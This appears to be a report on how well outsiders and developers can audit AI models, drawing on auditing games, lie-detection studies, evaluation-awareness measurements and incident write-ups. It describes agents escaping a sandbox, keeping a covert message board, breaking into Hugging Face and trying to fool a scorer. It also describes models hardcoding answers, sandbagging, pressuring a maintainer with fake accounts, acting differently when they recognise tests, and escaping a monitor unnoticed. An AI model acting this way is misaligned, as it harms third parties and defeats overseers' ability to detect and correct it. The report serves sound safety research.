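| White-box: changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

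The white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. They helped most on models trained on invented documents and given the weaker training against confession, where five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points.

An auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box tool, so deeper access can't make a model harder to audit, but it can waste the auditor's time. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models to be more honest, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed false leads. Another tool breaks a model's internal activity into labelled features. The tool highlighted features about competitive programming in a model that cheated at programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles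 and code, and missed the cheating. A stronger auditor might have made better use of the same evidence.

The best tool also depended on the behaviour. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one of them, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with a tool that answers questions about the model's internal activity. No white-box tool helped with the models that flattered Anthropic's researchers. But when these models had to write the user's next message, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

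For an outsider, 58% is probably too optimistic. Continuing raw text and writing the start of the model's reply both go beyond ordinary chat, and a developer can withhold them without closing anyone's account. The 35.5% in the top row is a closer estimate for an outsider with only a chat window. Sheshadri and colleagues also didn't give the auditor any training data, so their results can't show how much it would have helped.

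### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues asked how far an auditor can make up for missing access with more queries or more computing power. They used a small neural network as the auditor and gave it three tasks, training it on cases with known answers and testing it on new ones. They varied the auditor's access, the number of queries and the size of the network, and repeated each combination 64 times.

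One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. A gap of 1 would mean that the classifier always predicts yes for one group and no for the other. The auditor saw the classifier's responses to 4 to 100 queries. For the larger auditor networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

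A fairness gap is a fact about outputs, so an auditor can estimate it by counting them. Suppose a classifier approves about half of each group, and an auditor divides n queries equally between the groups. The standard error of the measured gap, which is roughly how far chance will throw it off, is:

√(0.25/(n/2) + 0.25/(n/2)) = 1/√n

That is 0.1 with 100 queries and 0.01 with 10,000. An outsider who can pay for 10,000 queries would therefore gain little from access to the weights, which supports O'Neil's view of discrimination audits.

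Another task was to detect falsified answers. For example, when a lender's model rejects an applicant, the developer might instead show the auditor the model's approval of a very similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

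An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, no matter how many queries or how much computing power they had. Either answer is plausible for a borderline applicant, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the swap. Seeing the numerical score behind each answer added 0.08 on average. Seeing the classifier's internal layers added about another 0.11, because they carried traces of the applicant the model had actually assessed.

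This result weakens O'Neil's argument when the company supplies the records, because an auditor can't tell from a yes or no in a file whether someone changed it. It matters less to an outsider who queries a released model through an ordinary account, because a developer that doesn't know who is auditing can't easily choose which answers to falsify. Any internal signals the auditor saw in the experiment came unaltered from the approved applicant. A developer that altered them to match the rejected applicant would be harder to catch.

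The last task was to detect lies by four open-weight large language models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The lies were wrong answers that the models gave to simple factual questions when instructed to deceive. One model claimed that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table shows the average AUROC for the largest auditor network, and each column adds to the access in the previous one.

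| Transcripts used to train the auditor | Reply text only | With word probabilities | With the internal layer nearest the output | With all six layers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Goyal and colleagues use the term "exchange rate" for how much of one resource makes up for a lack of another. Extra transcripts were a poor substitute for inside access. Even with word probabilities, which many services don't provide, a detector built from 3,000 transcripts was slightly worse than one built from 100 transcripts and a single internal layer. Computing power was no substitute either, since a network 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

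More varied data might have helped the outsider more. There were only about 450 factual statements for each model, so beyond a certain point extra transcripts repeated statements the auditor had already seen. An outsider can add variety by writing new statements.

How well extra transcripts make up for less inside access also depends on the model. For the Mistral model, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored 0.88, better than the 0.85 from 100 transcripts and one layer. For Alibaba's Qwen, the larger set of transcripts also scored 0.88, but 100 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. An outsider can't tell which case applies to a closed model without seeing inside it, and a regulator that set its access rules by testing one model could get them wrong for another.

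These results could still help an auditor negotiate by showing which kind of access is worth asking for. BASF, by contrast, offered up to $1 a share to see Engelhard's books without knowing what was in them. For detecting lies, nearly all the benefit came from one layer, which Goyal and colleagues averaged over the whole reply and compressed to 256 numbers. A developer could send an auditor those 256 numbers for each reply without sharing the weights, though the auditor would have to trust the developer to calculate them honestly.

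### New kinds of lies

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, chose a wrong answer to one, or misdescribed their own character. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When Meta's Llama deliberately chose a wrong answer to a dangerous question, the detector with full access scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

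More data sometimes made this worse. With internal layers, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 lowered the average score on new kinds of lies by 0.015 to 0.028. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie in the internal activity, rather than lying in general. When the signal is rich, more examples can teach a detector the wrong pattern more thoroughly.

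Inside access still helped with new kinds of lie, although auditors became unreliable both with and without it. Goyal and colleagues give scores for reply text alone and for full access across eight combinations of model and new kind of lie. Full access raised the average score from 0.54 to 0.68. The average gain of about 0.13 was much the same as for familiar lies, but individual gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.27.

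This doesn't quite fit the prediction from takeovers that seeing the books should help little when neither side knows the answer. Neither auditor had seen this kind of lie before, yet the one with inside access still did better on average. The model's internal activity apparently contained some of the information that both auditors lacked.

Goyal and colleagues tested only part of the access an insider has, leaving out retraining, training data and internal documents. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and the largest language model had 72 billion weights. The scores are also minimums, because a better-designed auditor might find more with the same access.

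### Planted and natural behaviour

Researchers plant a behaviour in a model so that they can check an auditor's answer, but the way they plant it affects what the auditor finds. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used several training methods to make 163 small models with a medical bias. The models were too ready to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, to treat young patients aggressively, or to give Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor questioned each model, with or without white-box tools, and a second AI scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5.

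All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, but one of them lowered the average score by 0.21 on the age bias. Chat alone worked best on models that mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in their written reasoning, where the auditor could read it.

Among the models with the racial bias, the tools revealed more about those that had kept more of their medical knowledge through the training. In one example, two models gave the same biased answer to a question. Readings from the more knowledgeable model showed both the patient's race and words such as "minimal", which hinted at the undertreatment. Readings from the other showed only the race. An auditor's success on test models could therefore depend on how the models were trained, though Wang and colleagues caution that their findings are only correlational.

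A more basic problem is that planted behaviour may be unusually easy to see from inside. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes and oddities that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code that picks a random number using two values named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it said the code would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the values "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had misled it.

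Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of cases like this and used them to test three AI auditors. Each auditor read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. In some tests, the auditor could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied or with any of the three auditors.

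They think the tools succeeded before because a planted behaviour puts something out of place inside the model. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, the word shows up in its internal activity even when nothing in the conversation suggests it. The cause of a natural mistake, by contrast, is usually in the prompt, where an outsider can already see it. The tools generally picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool, which describes internal activity in plain English, stated the connection in only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered.

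This fits the takeover prediction better than the results on lies do. A planted behaviour is like a clause in a hidden contract, because somebody knows about it and has tried to conceal it. Inside access sometimes helped auditors find planted behaviour, but it didn't help them predict behaviour that nobody had planted. However, Karvonen and colleagues let the auditors read the internal activity but not change it, and didn't test whether the weights would have revealed more.

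An outsider can run the experiment that explained Gemma's mistake, because it requires only queries. A full investigation by an AI agent costs about $1 to $2. An auditor who changes one thing in a prompt and repeats the test 30 times has good evidence about the effect of that change, though Casper and colleagues are right that black-box explanations are often unreliable.

The same experiment can't settle questions that have no clean test, such as whether a model behaved better because it privately suspected it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic used tools of this kind on such questions in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, and mostly hedged about how far to trust the results. Even with access that outsiders lack, Anthropic had no known answers to check the tools against.

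## Does the developer know what its own model will do?

A friendly bidder gains from negotiating because the target's managers know things that aren't in the accounts. AI developers also know a lot about their models that they don't publish, but a finished model can surprise them too. An auditor who wins a developer's cooperation might therefore learn less than a friendly bidder.

### Liabilities and dispositions

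A developer knows what material it chose for training and how it scored the model's attempts. It has the results of its internal tests, logs of how people use the model, and reports of past incidents. It can also run versions that outsiders never see, such as ones without safeguards. In an April 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic listed usage patterns and experience with earlier models among its evidence. All of this is asymmetric information, which an auditor could get by asking if the developer answered honestly.

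Nobody has a record of how a model will respond to a situation that no one has tested. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

A company's hidden liabilities usually begin with something a person did, such as signing a lease or guaranteeing a loan, that someone recorded in the ledger or should have. But a model can acquire a disposition without anyone choosing it or writing it down. OpenAI describes a training task in which a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The model used a fault in the set-up to get the original and copied it. The automatic scorer rewarded the copy, which made the model more likely to cheat again, and OpenAI's training records showed the cheating as a good score.

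### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their safeguards turned off. It ran them as agents in an environment that should have had no open route to the internet. The agents got out, broke into Hugging Face, and took credentials and some private data. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI used only internally, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the dates.

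| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | During training, agents tried to get around limits on internet access, left notes for one another on a shared internal server, and reached the internet | Around 26 May, an internal team saw some of the notes and some forbidden internet use |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the test but let the test continue |
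| 4–7 July | The agents' heavy traffic made the server fail | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–21 July | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day |

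Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened. Hugging Face found it first but didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* singles out the sightings in May and the alert of 27 June as warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also admits that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know that the agents had a message board, or understand the significance of their communication. One team had seen the board in use in May, and the staff who handled the June alert had seen it too, but the information hadn't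 reached those leaders.

When staff rebuilt the server, they blocked the routes that the agents had used. On 8 July, one day after testing resumed, agents found another way to leave each other notes. These agents ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained while the first message board was in use. Repairing the server left the disposition behind this behavior in the model's weights, whereas a company can get rid of a bad contract by cancelling it.

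OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The test contained 898 tasks, and no model has ever solved 198 of them, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and it let some of them reason for far longer than its products do. (Outside investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.)

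Nobody could have predicted the exact attack from this. But the combination was less unexpected than OpenAI suggests, because the trouble in May had also started with tasks that agents couldn't complete as set.

### Records that nobody had read

After the incident, OpenAI searched the recorded reasoning and actions from millions of past runs. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the incident. In one of those runs, agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment that they had no legitimate reason to use. The rate of forbidden messages between agents had stayed roughly level, but the share of serious ones, such as those passing on data, had risen sharply.

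All of this was in OpenAI's files before the break-in, but nobody had looked for it. This case doesn't fit neatly into either kind of uncertainty from the takeover studies. The developer had the information and the outsider didn't, as with asymmetric uncertainty, but the developer couldn't have answered a question about it.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with the break-ins by its own models, which it later listed in its prospectus. In July 2026, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents. In August, staff gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came across transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic then ran an automatic scan of about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found nothing else as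 serious. One person reading those 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each would need more than 750 years of full-time work.

A developer can also misread the record. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that it shouldn't have relied on what Claude said it believed. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the transcripts, those that read the model's reasoning after the fact were misled too. They missed the worst incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was being done.

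OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That may be true, but OpenAI checked this after it knew what to look for.

RBS was in a similar position in 2007, when it had all the files on its own credit assets and still misjudged those assets. A bidder or auditor given the same files can at least read them with different assumptions.

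### How much can anyone read from the weights?

If researchers could read a model's dispositions directly from its weights and internal activity, a developer would have something close to a complete record of them. Barez and colleagues think the field is a long way from this. They describe a gap between what models can do and how well people understand their workings, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

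One of the more ambitious methods of 2026 translates a model's internal activity into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work as a pair. The first copy receives the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point and writes a short description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

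FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. On three Claude models, the method scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The score covers the numbers in one layer of the model, so it doesn't mean that the method explains 60–80% of what the models do. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a model's behaviour they can explain.

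Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an auditing test of the method on a version of Claude in which researchers had planted a hidden motive, the same one as in the auditing game with the chocolate recipes. An AI auditor using the method discovered the motive in 12–15% of attempts, without access to the training data. Without the method, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading internal activity.

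That is at least four times the success rate, but the auditor still failed in more than five attempts out of six. If each attempt succeeds 13% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have about a 75% chance of including the right answer (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but the auditor would then have up to ten different theories and would need some other way to tell which was correct. Anthropic calls the test a toy model. Karvonen and colleagues' work on natural mistakes also suggests that planted faults are easier to detect by looking inside the model than accidental ones.

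The English descriptions can also be wrong. Some mention phrases that never appeared in the text the model was reading. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), citing results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, notes that such errors don't become rarer with more training. An auditor can catch these errors by checking the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasons that way.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) attributes the problem to the scoring. A good score shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the right internal state, not that it describes the state correctly. Similarly, a library shelf mark is enough to find a book but doesn't describe what the book is about.

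Experiments answer part of this objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude complete a rhyming couplet, and the tool's description of its internal state mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into numbers, and used the difference to adjust the model's internal state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that results like this show a causal connection, but they think a similar experiment about rewards leaves open whether the state was a belief, a record of the instructions or something else.

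The method has been most useful for suggesting where a developer should look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian and other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating some users as native Russian speakers, which led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. An outsider could have noticed the Russian replies but couldn't have searched the training data. Anthropic had the data but needed the tool to find the fault in it.

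### Flaws that outsiders found first

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Within days, users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company's test results had looked good, but it later admitted that none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some of its testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update on the strength of the test results. Users with no inside access found the flaw by talking to the model about their own lives.

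The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made a more alarming discovery in July 2026 while measuring the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the model an open internet connection, and the usual safeguards were not in place. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. In the worst case, the report says, the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

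Anthropic had audited Mythos 5 before release. It disclosed its own first three incidents two days after AISI's discovery, and one of them also involved Mythos 5. In September it acknowledged that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of AISI's test, or about 21%. At that rate, ten runs would have had a 90% chance of revealing the behaviour. Anthropic could easily have done ten runs, but it would have had to think of the right situation. It says it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted limits and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

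AISI hadn't predicted the behaviour either. It said publicly that the actions "were to an extent and severity we did not anticipate", The Record reports. AISI, the outsider, was as uncertain as the developer and discovered the behaviour by accident during a routine test. This supports the idea that outsiders can do nearly as well as developers when neither knows the answer. But AISI could test the model with its safeguards off, which an outsider can't do without the developer's cooperation.

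### Experiments on copies

A developer can test its model by running an exact copy as often as it likes. If neither the owner nor the bidder in an oil company takeover knows whether the company's drill will strike oil, they can't find out by talking to each other or by drilling a copy of the field.

Anthropic reran its incidents by restarting a model from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes after changing the evidence in front of it, and recording what it did next. In one incident, an internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. It carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Hints that the surroundings were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was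 unmistakable.

Anthropic had none of these answers in its files before the experiments. A single transcript can't provide them, because a model that stops in only 5% of runs might happen to stop in that one. With 100 reruns, researchers can estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points.

AISI ran similar experiments. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated their test as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other developers' models. Interviewing a model is therefore a poor substitute for running it, whereas a bidder has few alternatives to interviewing a target's managers.

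An AI developer that cooperates can therefore give outsiders the tools to run their own tests, as well as answer their questions. An outsider can repeat a test on a released model but can't restart a run from the middle of the developer's logs, remove the safeguards or run an unreleased model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. With that access, they could investigate questions that the developer hasn't answered or thought to ask.

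Experiments reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. They cover only the situations somebody thinks to try, and a safe copy of a dangerous situation differs from the real thing. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. Anthropic also looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, with full access to the weights and training data, and found no single explanation.

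### The developer's private results

Developers' private results still give them a large advantage over outsiders, partly because they have used the model for longer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, while Anthropic was monitoring the model's use inside the company. By the time outsiders can query a model, its developer may have been using it internally for months.

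Developers can also see behaviour that rarely appears in their products. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often its models broke into systems outside the task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. Suppose a model breaks into such systems in 10% of runs without those additions and 0.1% of runs with them. A developer testing the model alone needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in, while an outsider testing the product needs about 3,000.

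Private results are most useful for learning about dispositions that a model has already shown. In early July, nobody could have known that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face. But an auditor could have asked, without running any experiment, whether agents had ever got around the limits on their internet access. A truthful answer would have been that they had done so in May. The auditor would have had to ask the right people, because the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet know about the message board.

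## What if the model can tell it is being tested?

An AI model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. An auditor could then test it carefully, count the failures correctly and still be wrong about how it behaves with users. In a takeover, a company's managers may make its accounts look better than they are, but its factories make the same number of cars a day whether or not a bidder is watching.

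Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel vehicles to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 when they measured emissions on ordinary roads, where one car produced up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn the same kind of behaviour in training without its developer intending it or knowing about it.

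### Three ways a test can mislead

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. The term doesn't imply consciousness. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, treats evaluation awareness as a by-product of a more general skill. Training improves a model's ability to reason about its circumstances because that helps it complete tasks, and the same ability lets it detect when a task looks artificial.

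If a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual, the auditor will underestimate how often it misbehaves. Recognising the test does no harm if the model still behaves as usual.

A model might also mislead an auditor about its abilities by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it deliberately failed questions about making a virus, for example, it would look safe to release without safeguards.

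The third problem is that a model may give whatever answer the grader rewards. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a grader that can't tell real solutions from fake ones reinforces both. UK AISI describes a hacking test that had no solution because the institute had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's test systems, which set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss some attempts.

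A developer could produce any of these results deliberately, by training a model on the test questions or submitting a special version. In April 2025 Meta ranked high on a public leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. An auditor can investigate this kind of deception much as a bidder investigates false accounts, by obtaining files, questioning staff and relying on penalties for lying.

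These methods don't work if the developer never intended the behaviour. Its staff can honestly vouch for test results that are wrong, because the model misled them too. From outside, this may look identical to a case where the developer did intend the behaviour.

### How often models recognise a test

Researchers can look for remarks about a test in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They can also ask the model afterwards what the task was for. If they have access to its internal activity, they can look there for signs that it recognized the test, even if its written output never mentions one.

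These measures give very different results. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, and Järviniemi and colleagues measured Claude Mythos 5 for AISI. For the newer Mythos 5.2, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports a figure from AISI's tests, and cheema's critical review, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), includes one from Anthropic.

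| Model | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Remarks about a test in the written reasoning | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | Internal signs of recognition that the model didn't put into words | 6.5% |
| Mythos 5 | Remarks that the task might be a test of its alignment | 2% |
| Mythos 5 | Answers that identified this purpose when researchers asked afterwards | 45% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Runs of one AISI test in which it considered whether this was an evaluation | 96% |
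| Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that recognition shaped a real choice, in Anthropic's audits | 43% |

The table doesn't show a trend, since the tests differ as well as the models. The figures differ even for Mythos Preview alone. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, gives a third, reporting that in about 29% of audit transcripts the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

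Anthropic has applied the last measure in the table to several models. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect recognition of a test to something the model did. The share of transcripts with such a score was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear how common recognition is overall. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

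### How much recognition changes behaviour

To find out whether recognising a test matters, researchers have to change whether the model recognises it and keep everything else the same. Counting how often the model recognises a test doesn't show this.

Apollo Research did this with OpenAI's o3 by editing its written reasoning partway through a task and measuring how often the model took covert actions, such as withholding information from the user. When the researchers deleted remarks about a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks into other runs, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. These opposite effects would be hard to explain if the model were acting oddly only because someone had tampered with its reasoning.

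In a similar experiment on Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, another part of the same summary, the model then cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Its rates of misbehaviour stayed below those of two earlier, unaltered models.

An auditor could use results like these to correct a test score. Let r be the rate of misbehaviour in tests, u the rate in ordinary use, and a the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Let f be the fraction of its usual misbehaviour that remains when it does. Then:

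r = (1 − a)u + afu

so that:

u = r / (1 − a(1 − f))

In the o3 experiment that removed the remarks, f was 13.2/24.2, or about 0.55. If a model recognised 96% of tests and f was 0.55, its true rate of misbehaviour would be about 1.8 times the measured rate. If it never misbehaved when it recognised a test, f would be 0 and the true rate would be 25 times the measured rate. If it recognised only 43% of tests, the true rate would be 1.2 times the measured rate with f at 0.55, and 1.8 times with f at 0. An auditor therefore needs to know f as well as a, especially for the newest models. cheema's main criticism of Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 is that it contains almost no information about f.

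The formula assumes that recognition is equally likely in every test. It also doesn't help when a model never misbehaves in the tests, because it multiplies an observed failure rate of zero. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean runs would normally rule out a failure rate above 0.3%. But if the model recognised the test in 960 of them and always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other 40 are informative, and the true rate could be as high as 7.5%.

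AISI faced this problem when it investigated Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in 1% or less.

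Anthropic's models newer than Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models are better aligned or just better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

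A model can also notice that its surroundings are fake without concluding that anyone is judging its conduct. This may have the opposite effect, because a model that thinks the target isn't real and nobody would get hurt may attack more readily. The test would then overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret.

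Ignoring such results would be a mistake, though. In the original incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real person after reasoning that the person was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said its surroundings are simulated.

### Deliberate underperformance

There is less evidence that models hide their abilities on their own initiative. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings up to December 2025, reports that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but that AISI had not seen them try it spontaneously. Developers still check for this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has a section on it in the assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

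UK AISI tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging in the December 2025 auditing game, which had too few attempts to yield detection rates. The team examining the ten models couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones, even with access to the models' internal activity. Querying the models wasn't enough, because a model that underperforms convincingly looks just like a weaker model.

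Retraining worked better, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the underperforming models' full ability. Retraining sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterward didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less to an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the higher score is more useful in either case. But an outsider who can only query a closed model can't retrain it, and has to take a low score more or less at face value.

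### Written reasoning is becoming less useful

A model's written reasoning is the easiest place to look for a hidden motive because it is in ordinary language. It became useful for this partly by accident, since models solved hard problems better when they wrote out the steps, which people could then read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new but fragile opportunity for safety.

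It depends on models needing to write the steps down and being poor at controlling what they write. The second condition seemed secure as recently as March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that frontier models had little such control.

By November OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how different stages of training affect both conditions, and concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Models that predict text better can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and training by trial and error can give them more control over what they write. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants every frontier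 developer to publish the relationship between how well its models predict text and how much they can do without written reasoning.

AISI measured the change in its report of 2 December. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the comparison managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out a topic when researchers told them to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

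In another of AISI's tests, researchers told models to break out of a simulated environment while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. With the weakest defences, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version AISI tested had its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

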